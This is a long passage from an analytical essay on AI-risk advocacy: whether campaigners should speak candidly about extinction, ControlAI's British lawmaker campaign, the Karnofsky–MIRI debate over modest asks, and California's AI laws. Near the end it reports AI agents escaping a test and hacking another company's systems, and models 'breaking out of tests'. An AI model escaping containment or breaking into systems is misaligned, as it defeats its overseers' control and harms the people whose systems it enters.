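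Success stories are also a selected sample. An official who dislikes a blunt approach may not invite the speaker back, and organisations rarely publicise such meetings. The forum's curator found the essay only moderately convincing because so much depended on how the authors had collected the endorsements. When a reader posted a story in which Soares's manner had apparently backfired, Soares questioned its relevance and proposed deleting the thread. Others replied that the story was the same kind of evidence as his own.

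The timing may explain part of the good reception. One participant helped write a report for government, mostly in 2023, and met fierce resistance to the word "extinction" and even to "AGI". By 2025, they found whole offices that took the subject seriously. Another participant attributed the change almost entirely to improvements in AI. Soares thinks that is too simple, since congressional staff were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, and he suspects that blunt speakers helped cause the change. His friend from SB 1047 made the narrower point that even if courage worked in 2025, it might not have worked two years earlier.

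### How silence can sustain itself

Leahy and Alfour's claim that each silence makes the next more likely resembles a well-known idea in sociology. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) deals with decisions, such as joining a riot or a strike, that become safer as more people take part. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Calling for a stop to AI development is similar, because the tenth expert to do it risks much less ridicule than the first.

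Suppose ten experts all privately want a stop. Anna will say so whatever anyone else does. Ben will speak once one other person has, Carla once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for all nine others. Anna speaks, then Ben, then Carla, and eventually all ten have spoken. But if Ben were slightly more timid and waited for two people, Anna would speak and nobody would follow, because Ben and Carla would both be waiting for a second person to speak.

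| Thresholds of the ten experts | Average threshold | Number who speak |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

In the third row, Anna is the one who has become more timid, and nobody speaks. The last row adapts an example from Macy and Evtushenko's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020). On average, the experts in this row are much more willing to speak than those in any other group, but they all wait for someone else to begin.

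Under Granovetter's general rule, if *r* is the share of the group already speaking, the share speaking in the next round is *F*(*r*), the share whose threshold is *r* or lower. The process ends when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the second row, 10% are speaking after the first round, and only 10% have a threshold of 10% or less, so no one else starts speaking.

Granovetter warns that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what a group does. This helps Leahy and Alfour's argument, since a quiet profession may be full of people who would like a stop. But a profession in which most people don't want a stop would look the same from outside, so the silence cannot show that they secretly want one.

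The model also exaggerates how much depends on one person. Granovetter assumes that people know their thresholds exactly and never act early or late. Macy and Evtushenko let simulated people occasionally deviate from their thresholds, with an average error rate of about 3% in one version, and found that changing a single threshold then mattered much less. Sooner or later someone speaks before their threshold is reached, perhaps in a careless interview, and fills the gap. In larger groups, such accidents could even start a cascade when nobody would otherwise have spoken first. If Ben were more timid, that alone would therefore be unlikely to silence a whole profession for good, though a large gap in the thresholds still could.

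The economist Timur Kuran defines preference falsification as expressing, under social pressure, a preference that differs from one's private one (quoted in Econlib's *The prevalence of preference falsification*). Rasmusen (1998) explains that, in Kuran's theory, people weigh what they would like to happen and the satisfaction of speaking for themselves against how their answer will affect their reputation. An expert who wants a full stop but praises a reporting rule as all that anyone could need is falsifying a preference. An expert who supports the rule and stays silent about the stop is only withholding one, but may leave the audience with the same impression.

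Kuran's *Now out of Never* applies the idea to the revolutions of 1989. By hiding their dislike of communist rule, East Europeans misled everyone, themselves included, about the chance of overthrowing it. His earlier *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) uses the same mechanism to explain how a slight growth in visible opposition can bring down a government that seemed unshakeable. In the case of AI, experts who call a stop infeasible may likewise be judging by the small number of people who ask for one, a number that is small partly because of them. Soares reports that some members of Congress praised his book privately but would not endorse it, which is at least consistent with this.

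The comparison with revolutions has limits. The theory explains past upheavals better than it predicts new ones, because revolutions that surprised everybody are easy to find afterwards, while hidden majorities that never surfaced leave little trace. A stop to AI also faces obstacles that candour among researchers would not remove. When an interviewer asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

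### If one person pays the whole cost

Leahy and Alfour admit that a person who starts being publicly honest "will suffer a personal hit in the short term". Whether the hit is only short-term depends on other people. In the first row of the table, Anna stands alone only until Ben joins her, but in the second she does so indefinitely and may lose her access to officials without influencing anyone. She cannot tell beforehand which group she is in, because she cannot see other people's thresholds.

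If honesty is a duty regardless of its consequences, as Leahy and Alfour believe, this changes nothing. But it matters for their strategic argument, because a lone speaker who loses influence and achieves nothing has made the sacrifice that the tactical people were trying to avoid. The argument is much stronger when people act together. If Anna and the timid Ben agree to speak on the same day, their two voices are enough for Carla, and everyone else follows as before. Leahy and Alfour themselves proposed joint action, in which ARC and Open Philanthropy would issue a press release together calling for a stop, and safety staff at the AI companies would echo it. The 22-word statement on extinction had used the same method a few months earlier.

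Speaking candidly is also riskier for some people than for others. One participant in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* had once made much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour, but after moving to Washington became more sympathetic to people who work with government. A civil servant who publicly demands a global halt may lose a job in which she could have done some good, while a professor with tenure risks little more than mockery. Both can still answer truthfully when asked. The professor can also add a sentence to each policy paper saying that a global stop would be safer than the measure it recommends. This carries very little risk and makes it easier for the next person to say the same.

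## What happened when lawmakers were told about extinction risk

People who avoid mentioning extinction for tactical reasons are predicting that politicians will react badly. ControlAI heard the same prediction when it wrote a statement for British lawmakers to sign. García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the MPs and staffers who first saw the statement all said nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", and that at times she believed them. By May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed the statement.

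ControlAI's campaign is the most thorough real-world test of candour so far, because it used the word "extinction" with lawmakers individually and counted how many signed.

### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started in late 2024. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez says she first looked for politicians with a known interest in AI, which was slow, and then wrote to anybody. If they did not answer, she wrote again, and she reports that nobody got angry.

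Politicians who replied got a 45-minute briefing, usually from two ControlAI staff. Of the 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez had given by February 2026, 126 were with politicians in person and 14 with their staff alone. Most of the politicians knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot. One staffer told her ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes.

She begins a briefing by quoting the 22-word statement of 2023 and handing over the list of people who signed it. If she opened by asserting that AI could kill everyone, a listener would reasonably ask how, and she thinks a policy adviser from a campaign group lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Once the politician has read the names, she explains what might be worrying the signatories. Developers grow an AI system from large amounts of data rather than writing it line by line like other software, and they understand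 little of how it works. She also brings press articles and a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned, in which 87% of people in Britain wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

Some politicians reply that technology executives are exaggerating the danger to attract investment. García Martínez answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. Another politician assured her that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk.

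ControlAI then asks the politician to sign the statement and to suggest a colleague who might be interested. Afterwards it encourages signatories to speak publicly and act in Parliament by asking questions, joining debates or proposing changes to the law. García Martínez now mentions these steps early in the meeting, because one parliamentarian interrupted her to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do."

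### What the lawmakers signed

ControlAI's three-paragraph *Campaign Statement* opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It says specialised AI benefits science, medicine and public services, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by asking the UK to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

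The statement mixes candour and tact. The word "extinction" is in the first sentence. But the lawmakers who sign say only that eminent people have said AI could kill everyone, which is true whatever the lawmakers believe. The only danger they assert themselves is the danger to security.

Some supporters describe the statement in terms of security. The Labour MP Alex Sobel wrote in July 2026 that he had joined over 125 parliamentarians in "recognising superintelligence as a global and national security threat". *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), published in Fortune, describes the statement in much the same way. ControlAI describes its British work as a campaign "on preventing extinction risk from AI". The word "extinction" did not stop these lawmakers from signing, but their signatures don't show how many of them expect anything that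 bad.

Relying on authorities also gives a less accurate picture. The list of names is genuine, but it leaves out the scientists who think the danger is remote, so a politician who knows nothing else about the field could easily conclude that experts agree. An adviser could correct this by adding a sentence saying that some scientists disagree.

The request is harder to defend as candour. ControlAI wants a prohibition on superintelligence, but the statement calls for regulation. García Martínez writes that as parliamentarians came to understand the problem, her team could focus more directly on the case for a prohibition. A ban is a kind of binding regulation, but few people would guess from the statement that its drafters had one in mind. Whether ControlAI misled the early signatories depends on what its advisers told them in person, which outsiders cannot check. A lawmaker who looks the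 group up today will see its aim immediately, since ControlAI proposes prohibition directly under the headline of its home page, *Superintelligent AI*.

García Martínez advises campaigners to keep one message for all audiences. She argues that if they change it to please a party, they lose the chance to convince that party of the real problem, and will lose its trust when the inconsistency comes out. "Don't make arguments others can't repeat," she writes. In her meetings with politicians, party mattered less than personal background, such as having studied computer science or having a child working in technology, though she had expected Labour and Conservative meetings to feel quite different. She also recommends that campaigners tell lawmakers how certain they are of each claim and which parts of a proposal they would give up.

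ControlAI seems to have followed this advice across parties, but its message changed over time. A politician briefed in early 2025 probably heard more about regulation, and one briefed a year later probably heard more about prohibition. That is acceptable if the first politician could have learned about the larger aim by asking.

### How many signed

The most detailed figures come from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft, and the two writers recommend giving it more money. They declare this conflict of interest and invite criticism. The total is easy to check, though, because ControlAI publishes the names of about 120 signatories.

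By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, with about three advisers working on the UK. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. This rate excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting had properly begun. If all 160 meetings had been with new, uncommitted politicians, about 78 would have signed, so about 47 of the 125 signatories must have signed without being persuaded by a briefing. The post attributes only five to ten of these signatures to emails from ControlAI's subscribers. Many of the other signatories may have heard about the campaign from colleagues.

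García Martínez says that the first signatures were the hardest to get, that numbers then rose steadily, and that growth sped up after 40 to 50 signatures. Politicians found it easier to join when they saw colleagues they trusted on the list, as a threshold model would predict. The meetings' success rate also rose, from about one in three in May 2025 to nearly one in two a year later. But introductions from existing supporters tend to lead to people who are already sympathetic, which would raise the rate even if the list influenced nobody. García Martínez also thinks that sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development made politicians more receptive.

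The published totals suggest that the acceleration did not last. By mid-May 2025, one in three of about 70 politicians had signed, which is roughly 24 signatures, or about four a month. The rate then rose to about eleven a month, and ControlAI passed 100 signatures in December. After that it fell to about five a month, with the total reaching 125 in May 2026, and at the end of July Fortune still gave the number as "more than 125". The slowdown may have come because ControlAI had persuaded the most willing people first, or because its staff had turned to other work, such as drafting a bill.

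lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 is impressive. They chose campaigns that were varied, well known and fairly successful.

| Campaign | What people signed or joined | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on extinction risk and regulation | 125 lawmakers, including about 46 MPs | 16 months |
| Zero Hour | Support for a Climate and Nature Bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years |
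| People's Pledge | Call for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | Parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years |
| Conservative Environment Network | A set of broad principles | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Open letters against net zero policies | About 50 MPs | 3 years |
| Results UK | Parliamentary groups | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years |
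| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Pledge for local councillors | 1,152 councillors | 2 months |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | Pledge for voters | 223,737 voters | 12 months |

They conclude that ControlAI recruited at or near the fastest rate in the group, with less money and fewer advantages. It certainly started in a weaker position. Most of the climate campaigns began after Parliament had passed a climate law, and the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and wide public support, but few politicians had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI began.

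ControlAI compares less well if one counts only MPs, who have to face voters. It gained about 35 MPs a year, almost exactly as many as Zero Hour, while the People's Pledge gained 87 in its only year. Of ControlAI's other signatories, about 47 sit in the unelected House of Lords and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Still, three advisers warning about human extinction did well to match a climate campaign.

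### What the count leaves out

The campaign is a poor source of evidence about lawmakers who were put off. Its success rate excludes politicians who ignored the emails or refused a meeting, some of whom may have been busy and others of whom may have thought the subject absurd. Politicians who hated the briefing probably would not have said so. García Martínez notes that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor "I think this is stupid", so she pays attention to what they do afterwards. Roughly half of the uncommitted ones did not sign. They may have disliked the word "extinction", disagreed with the request or avoided signing things in general, and her accounts do not separate these reasons.

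ControlAI also had no comparison group. To learn whether candour helped, it would have needed to offer half the politicians, chosen at random, a statement that mentioned only "serious risks". The milder text might have persuaded 60% of them, or it might just as easily have persuaded 30% because it gave them less reason to care. Some of the effect may have come from the briefing itself, since most of these politicians had never had anyone explain AI to them for 45 minutes.

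The campaign did test the prediction that nobody would sign, and that prediction was wrong. García Martínez concludes that campaigners should demand much more evidence before changing a message they care deeply about than before changing a minor detail. This rule served her well here, but a campaigner who followed it when their central message really was driving people away would take a long time to notice.

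### Debates, an amendment and a bill

Signing commits a politician to very little, so what the signatories did next is better evidence of what they believed. Lord Fairfax, who had signed, went well beyond the statement when he led a debate in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026. He asked the government "to publicly recognise that superintelligence poses an extinction threat to humanity" and to seek an international agreement prohibiting it, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary debates. In another Lords debate three weeks later, a speaker compared such an agreement with the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, as recorded by Westminster Brief, a similar site. When Baroness Berger, another signatory, asked when superintelligence might arrive, the minister replied that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel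 Parliament, 2026).

In March, Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed amendment NC12 to a government bill on cyber security. The amendment, which Sobel drafted with ControlAI's input, would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. It defines an emergency as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on possible causes, including superintelligence. The House had not considered the amendment by early May.

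Sobel went further on 8 September, when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The first purpose listed in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK. The bill would also restrict technical steps towards it, create criminal offences punishable by fines or prison, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

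The bill defines the systems it covers by the damage they could do to UK security by subverting or displacing human authorities. In the passages of his speech that Out-Law quotes, Sobel talked about sovereignty and described superintelligent AI as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Like the amendment, this describes losing control in the language of national defence. That language need not be evasive, because a machine that nobody can shut down threatens security as well as survival. But the signatories have mostly replaced the language of extinction with more familiar terms, so ControlAI's experience is not evidence that Parliament will legislate in that language.

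Three days after the speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The letter is more informative than the original statement because it supports a ban outright. Several signatories, including John McDonnell and Lord Goldsmith, had also signed the statement, which suggests that the move from regulation to prohibition did not put them off. However, by then there had also been a summer of news about AI models breaking out of tests.

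The bill is unlikely to become law, because private members' bills, which individual MPs introduce without government backing, very rarely do. Its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, was due on 13 November. When time runs out on the Fridays set aside for such bills, any MP can block one by calling "Object". According to Westminster Brief, MPs did this in 2025 to bills including the Climate and Nature Bill, for which Zero Hour had recruited nearly twice as many parliamentarians as ControlAI had for its own campaign. By contrast, the government put a climate bill in its programme 18 months after the Big Ask campaign began, and that bill became law in 2008.

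### Access to ministers

The government can give a bill the time it needs, but ControlAI has had little access to ministers. In official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. lgonza and the co-author admit that the comparison is not like-for-like, because ControlAI mainly sought out backbenchers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. The disclosures also don't show what the companies asked for. But they do show that ControlAI has mostly persuaded people who cannot decide the matter.

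Ministers have refused to back the ban on superintelligent AI. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day Sobel introduced the bill that the government was exploring narrower measures on national security. When Lord Goldsmith asked what the government was discussing with other countries about superintelligence, it restated its policy that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because copyright law and a shortage of data centres already amounted to a ban (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). A lawyer told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. Developers who train AI on unlicensed material risk being sued by its owners, which is different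 from a prohibition.

The subject has nevertheless received more political attention. On 19 November Ben Lake, a Welsh MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, was due to lead the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the main Commons chamber, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that on 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems and that countries must urgently unite behind that principle.

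ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office, and its supporters had asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an agreement, so it may deserve some credit. But in the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham explained himself by quoting a letter he had received the day before. In it, the government's own AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The campaign may have made Burnham more receptive to the letter, or he may have responded to the letter alone.

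### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has a shorter record in North America. One employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and lgonza and the co-author say this work led to several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from over 90 congressional offices in a similar period, with the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time employee. The post gives no success rate for either country, so these figures show that legislators will agree to meet but not how they respond.

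*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Sanders and Casar, sets out the American ban that Sanders promised. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Out-Law thought in September that the bill was unlikely to make much progress against a Republican majority and an administration that favours AI development. Campaigners who asked for much less have won laws in some American states.

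## Asking for less than one thinks is needed

Few lawmakers today would vote to halt AI development, but many would vote for a reporting rule. A campaigner who wants a halt therefore has a reason to ask only for the rule. This misleads a lawmaker only if he leaves thinking that the rule would satisfy her. She can prevent that by adding, "I want a halt, and I support this bill." ControlAI's statement for British lawmakers had no sentence of this kind.

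A campaigner meets her duty of candour if she says both what she is asking for and what she thinks is needed. She still has to decide which of the two to spend her time on.

### Karnofsky's case for the smaller ask

Holden Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready*, from October 2023, is an early and unusually open defence of asking for less. He put the risk of a world run by AI with the wrong goals between 10% and 90% if companies built very powerful systems soon. He would have chosen a worldwide pause covering chip production and better algorithms as well as larger models, and he thought it might need to last decades. Yet he had spent months promoting responsible scaling policies (RSPs).

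One of Karnofsky's reasons was that people disagree about the danger. Some think it far-fetched. Others think it is real but expect researchers to solve it in time, partly by studying more capable systems. Still others care more about keeping the United States ahead. None of them would support an immediate pause, but all could agree that a company should stop if its tests revealed certain abilities. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was getting people to agree that a pause might ever be necessary, and that they could argue about the exact conditions later. He also thought good AI regulation would be very hard to design, so it made sense for somebody to make a first attempt and improve it.

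Karnofsky also feared that a campaign for a full pause would produce a bad partial one. A government might ban large training runs but let companies keep improving chips and algorithms. AI could then advance much faster after the ban ended than it would have without one. But he guessed, with little confidence, that an American law against training anything larger than existing models would probably do good, even with weak enforcement, and that executive orders the next president might overturn would do harm.

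Asking for less can also preserve political capital. Several people advised MIRI to stay well within the Overton window and not to lose credibility by seeming weird. An adviser who demands a halt at her first meeting with a legislator may not get a second, and will then have no say when the legislator drafts a rule. Even a weak rule may also create an office whose staff understand AI and have the power to demand documents from companies. A government that later wanted a halt would need people like that to enforce it.

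Many people who ask for modest measures want no more than that. In a reply to MIRI's strategy, Matthew Barnett put the chance of doom this century below 20%, called the case for shutting down the field premature, and said that AI would most likely be very good for people alive today.

Karnofsky disclosed that he had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. One reader, whose own views were very close to the first half of the essay, wondered how far that interest explained why he favoured company policies. The question is fair, but the strength of his argument about coalitions doesn't depend on who made it.

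### MIRI's case against it

In a dispute over a tax rate, a campaigner who gets half of what she wants is usually better off than one who gets nothing, but MIRI thinks AI is different. Its communications strategy aims to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and MIRI believes nothing less will prevent human extinction. If that is true, a law that makes companies write reports while they build the fatal system won't save anyone. MIRI feared that ordinary politics would leave most legislation "ground down into ineffective compromises".

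MIRI also argues that a modest request gives lawmakers the wrong idea. It expects them to pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, "including their children". A legislator who has heard only the case for a reporting rule has no reason to support anything stronger.

One reader who welcomed the strategy thought that people in AI policy put too much effort into saying "things that will get you points". This reader's impression was that many American policymakers had heard that AI was frightening because of bioweapons, but had never heard a clear argument about AI escaping human control. If this impression is right, the omission matters for policy as well as honesty, because the two dangers call for different laws. A legislator worried about bioweapons might restrict what a chatbot tells the public, which would do nothing about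 a system that a company uses only internally.

MIRI accepted that officials might ignore it or stop inviting it for a while. But while it argued for a shutdown, it also openly made a smaller request. It asked governments and AI companies to install an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power and procedures that would let them halt dangerous development if they ever decided to. The off-switch is part of the halt that MIRI wants, so it is hard to see how getting it could make a halt less likely.

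Governments might treat a modest measure, such as a reporting law or a company policy, as sufficient. Karnofsky admitted this risk for responsible scaling policies (RSPs), saying that governments might "simply enshrine RSPs into regulation" and go no further. He replied that if voters wanted strict rules, the companies' promises would become the minimum, and if voters did not, promises were better than nothing. He also disliked opposing an improvement because people might mistake it for a solution.

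### What the choice depends on

An example with invented numbers shows where Karnofsky and MIRI disagree. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 30% if governments do nothing, 28% under a reporting law and 5% under a worldwide halt. Suppose also that a campaign for a halt has a 6% chance of success and otherwise achieves nothing. Success would reduce the risk by 25 percentage points, so the campaign reduces it by 1.5 points on average.

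A campaign for the reporting law has a 50% chance of success. If it fails, there is still a 2% chance that governments adopt a halt later for reasons of their own. If it succeeds, call the chance of a later halt *s*. The average reduction in risk, in percentage points, is then

½ × [25*s* + 2(1 − *s*)] + ½ × (0.02 × 25) = 1.25 + 11.5*s*

The last column of the table repeats the sum for someone who thinks that the reporting law prevents nothing by itself.

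| Chance of a later halt once the law has passed (*s*) | Campaign for a halt | Campaign for the law, if the law removes 2 points | Campaign for the law, if the law removes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the law displaces a halt) | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 2% (the law makes no difference) | 1.50 | 1.48 | 0.50 |
| 8% (the law leads towards a halt) | 1.50 | 2.17 | 1.25 |

If the law removes two points and has no effect on the chance of a halt, the two campaigns are almost equally good, so even a small effect on that chance would decide which is better. The break-even value of *s* is about 2.2%. For someone with MIRI's view of weak laws, *s* has to exceed 10%, so passing the law would have to make a later halt five times as likely.

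The campaigner could also ask for both the law and the halt. Suppose her openness about the halt cuts the law's chances from 50% to 40%, but a halt has a 6% chance whether or not the law passes. She then removes about 2.25 points, more than any other entry in the table. This result depends on lawmakers still listening to the larger demand after granting the smaller one, which MIRI doubts they would do.

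Nobody knows the value of *s*, but there is some evidence about how much a strong demand harms the person who makes it, whether it helps more moderate allies, and what has happened after a weak law passed.

### What a strong demand does to allies

If MIRI demands a worldwide shutdown, a campaigner who wants audits may look reasonable by comparison, or voters may decide that everyone worried about AI is a crank. Either would be a radical flank effect, a change in support for a movement's moderate groups caused by its more radical ones.

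*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. In the first, people read about an animal rights group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description never changed. Depending on the version they read, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all eating of animals, and it either marched peacefully or blocked offices and doused delivery trucks with blood. The second experiment did the same with climate groups. The radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, while the moderate one allowed 15 years for cars and heating.

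Radical tactics by one group slightly increased support for a moderate group. Average support for the moderate climate group was 73.2 when the other group damaged property and threw stones, and 69.3 when it marched peacefully. In the animal rights experiment, which used a different scale, the figures were 5.25 and 5.01. Both differences are about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is small compared with how much support varied among participants.

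Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. MIRI's aims are radical but its tactics are not, since it writes books rather than organising protests. These results therefore give little reason to expect that a blunt demand for a shutdown will help people who ask for audits. They do suggest that the group making the demand will lose support. Support for the first animal rights group was 4.46 when its aims were moderate and 2.53 when they were radical, a drop about eight times as large as the benefit that radical tactics brought to the moderates.

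Simpson and colleagues point out that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast between them more likely. No opponent told them that the groups were the same, as an industry lobbyist might. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* cites other researchers who argue that extreme actions can alienate people from a whole movement, including its moderates.

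### What it does to the speaker

Experts have a particular reason to fear making strong demands, because much of their influence comes from seeming impartial. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this on 1,235 Americans (The Scientist, *The Science of Science Advocacy*). Each participant read a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr. Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him, which ranged from a report of new findings to a call for a specific policy. As one of the researchers explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, Wilson's credibility did not noticeably fall when he called for action in general, or even for limits on emissions from coal plants. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Which policy he recommended seems to have mattered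 more than whether he recommended one.

A Facebook post is a mild form of advocacy, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* notes that the experiment did not cover opinion articles, rallies or civil disobedience. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested a stronger form in *Controversy matters*, showing 2,453 Americans a newspaper opinion piece by Dr. Wilson on one of four subjects. In some versions he only described a danger. In others he added either an uncontroversial proposal, such as signs about hand washing to prevent flu, or a controversial one, such as compulsory flu shots.

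Compared with making no proposal, proposing compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. The controversial proposal on severe weather raised it by 0.26 points, and the one on climate change made no difference. For a campaigner choosing between a large and a small request, comparing the two proposals with each other is more useful. The controversial one left Wilson 0.60 points less credible than the other one on flu, 0.28 points less credible on climate, about equally credible on severe weather, and 0.22 points more credible on marijuana. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, but they don't support a general rule that bold proposals ruin an expert's reputation.

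Scientists can keep their credibility without changing anybody's mind. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, told 2,856 Americans about an environmental scientist who endorsed or joined a climate protest, and found that this did not reduce support for oil and gas drilling. All these participants were members of the public reading about familiar subjects. A senator's aide might react quite differently to a computer scientist asking for a worldwide halt.

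### California's large bill and its small one

California provides the closest thing to a test with real laws, because the same politician tried a stronger bill and then a weaker one. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, it would have required outside audits of AI companies and a "kill switch" on their models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against it. Mission Local reports that eight Californian members of Congress also wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

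*SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an essay from the supporters' camp, says that opponents in Silicon Valley tried to present the bill as an attempt by "nanny-state Democrats" to crush progress. In effect, they accused its supporters of hiding their real aim. The accusation was weak against the campaigners who feared extinction, since many had said so in public, but it was stronger against the wider coalition. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill in a letter that, by the essay's own account, made it sound as if the union mainly objected to AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs, neither of which the bill was about. A later open letter put more emphasis on existential risk, so the union's supporters may have had both concerns, but a governor who read only the first letter would have misunderstood what the bill was meant to prevent.

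After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, and in July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener used their report to expand a second bill, SB 53. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from his office, emphasises disclosure. Another says that the bill "codifies" safety commitments that companies had already made voluntarily. According to MultiState (2025), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

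Wiener asked for less the second time, but critics could hardly accuse him of hiding a wish for more, since he had steered the stronger bill through the legislature a year earlier. SB 53's critics complained that its promoters oversold it. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reported that lobbying had weakened the bill and that it traded away provisions on safety and liability. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell added that late amendments had narrowed the protection for employees who report dangers, even though the state advertised it. Such overselling makes displacement more likely, because voters who think they already have strong protection will not ask for it.

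The smaller ask succeeded in getting legislation passed. When Newsom signed SB 53, New York's legislature had already passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, which was awaiting the signature of that state's governor. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced AI (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

### Did the small law lead to a larger one?

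*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) calls SB 53 a "critical first step" that should not be the last. The law makes companies disclose what they know about the dangers of their systems, and legislators can use that evidence to write better laws. In this way, a weak law could make a strong one more likely.

SB 53 did not work in the first major case. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original bill. By late August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, was asking the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

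Stronger bills followed on 7 December. In *RTFB*, a blog post that goes through two of them clause by clause, Mowshowitz (2026) says AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to "what it should have been in the first place". SB 27 would limit how much computing power companies may devote to using AI to develop better AI, and could let the government set limits on how fast or how far AI advances. White (2026) reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the state's attorney general helped present SB 27. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium.

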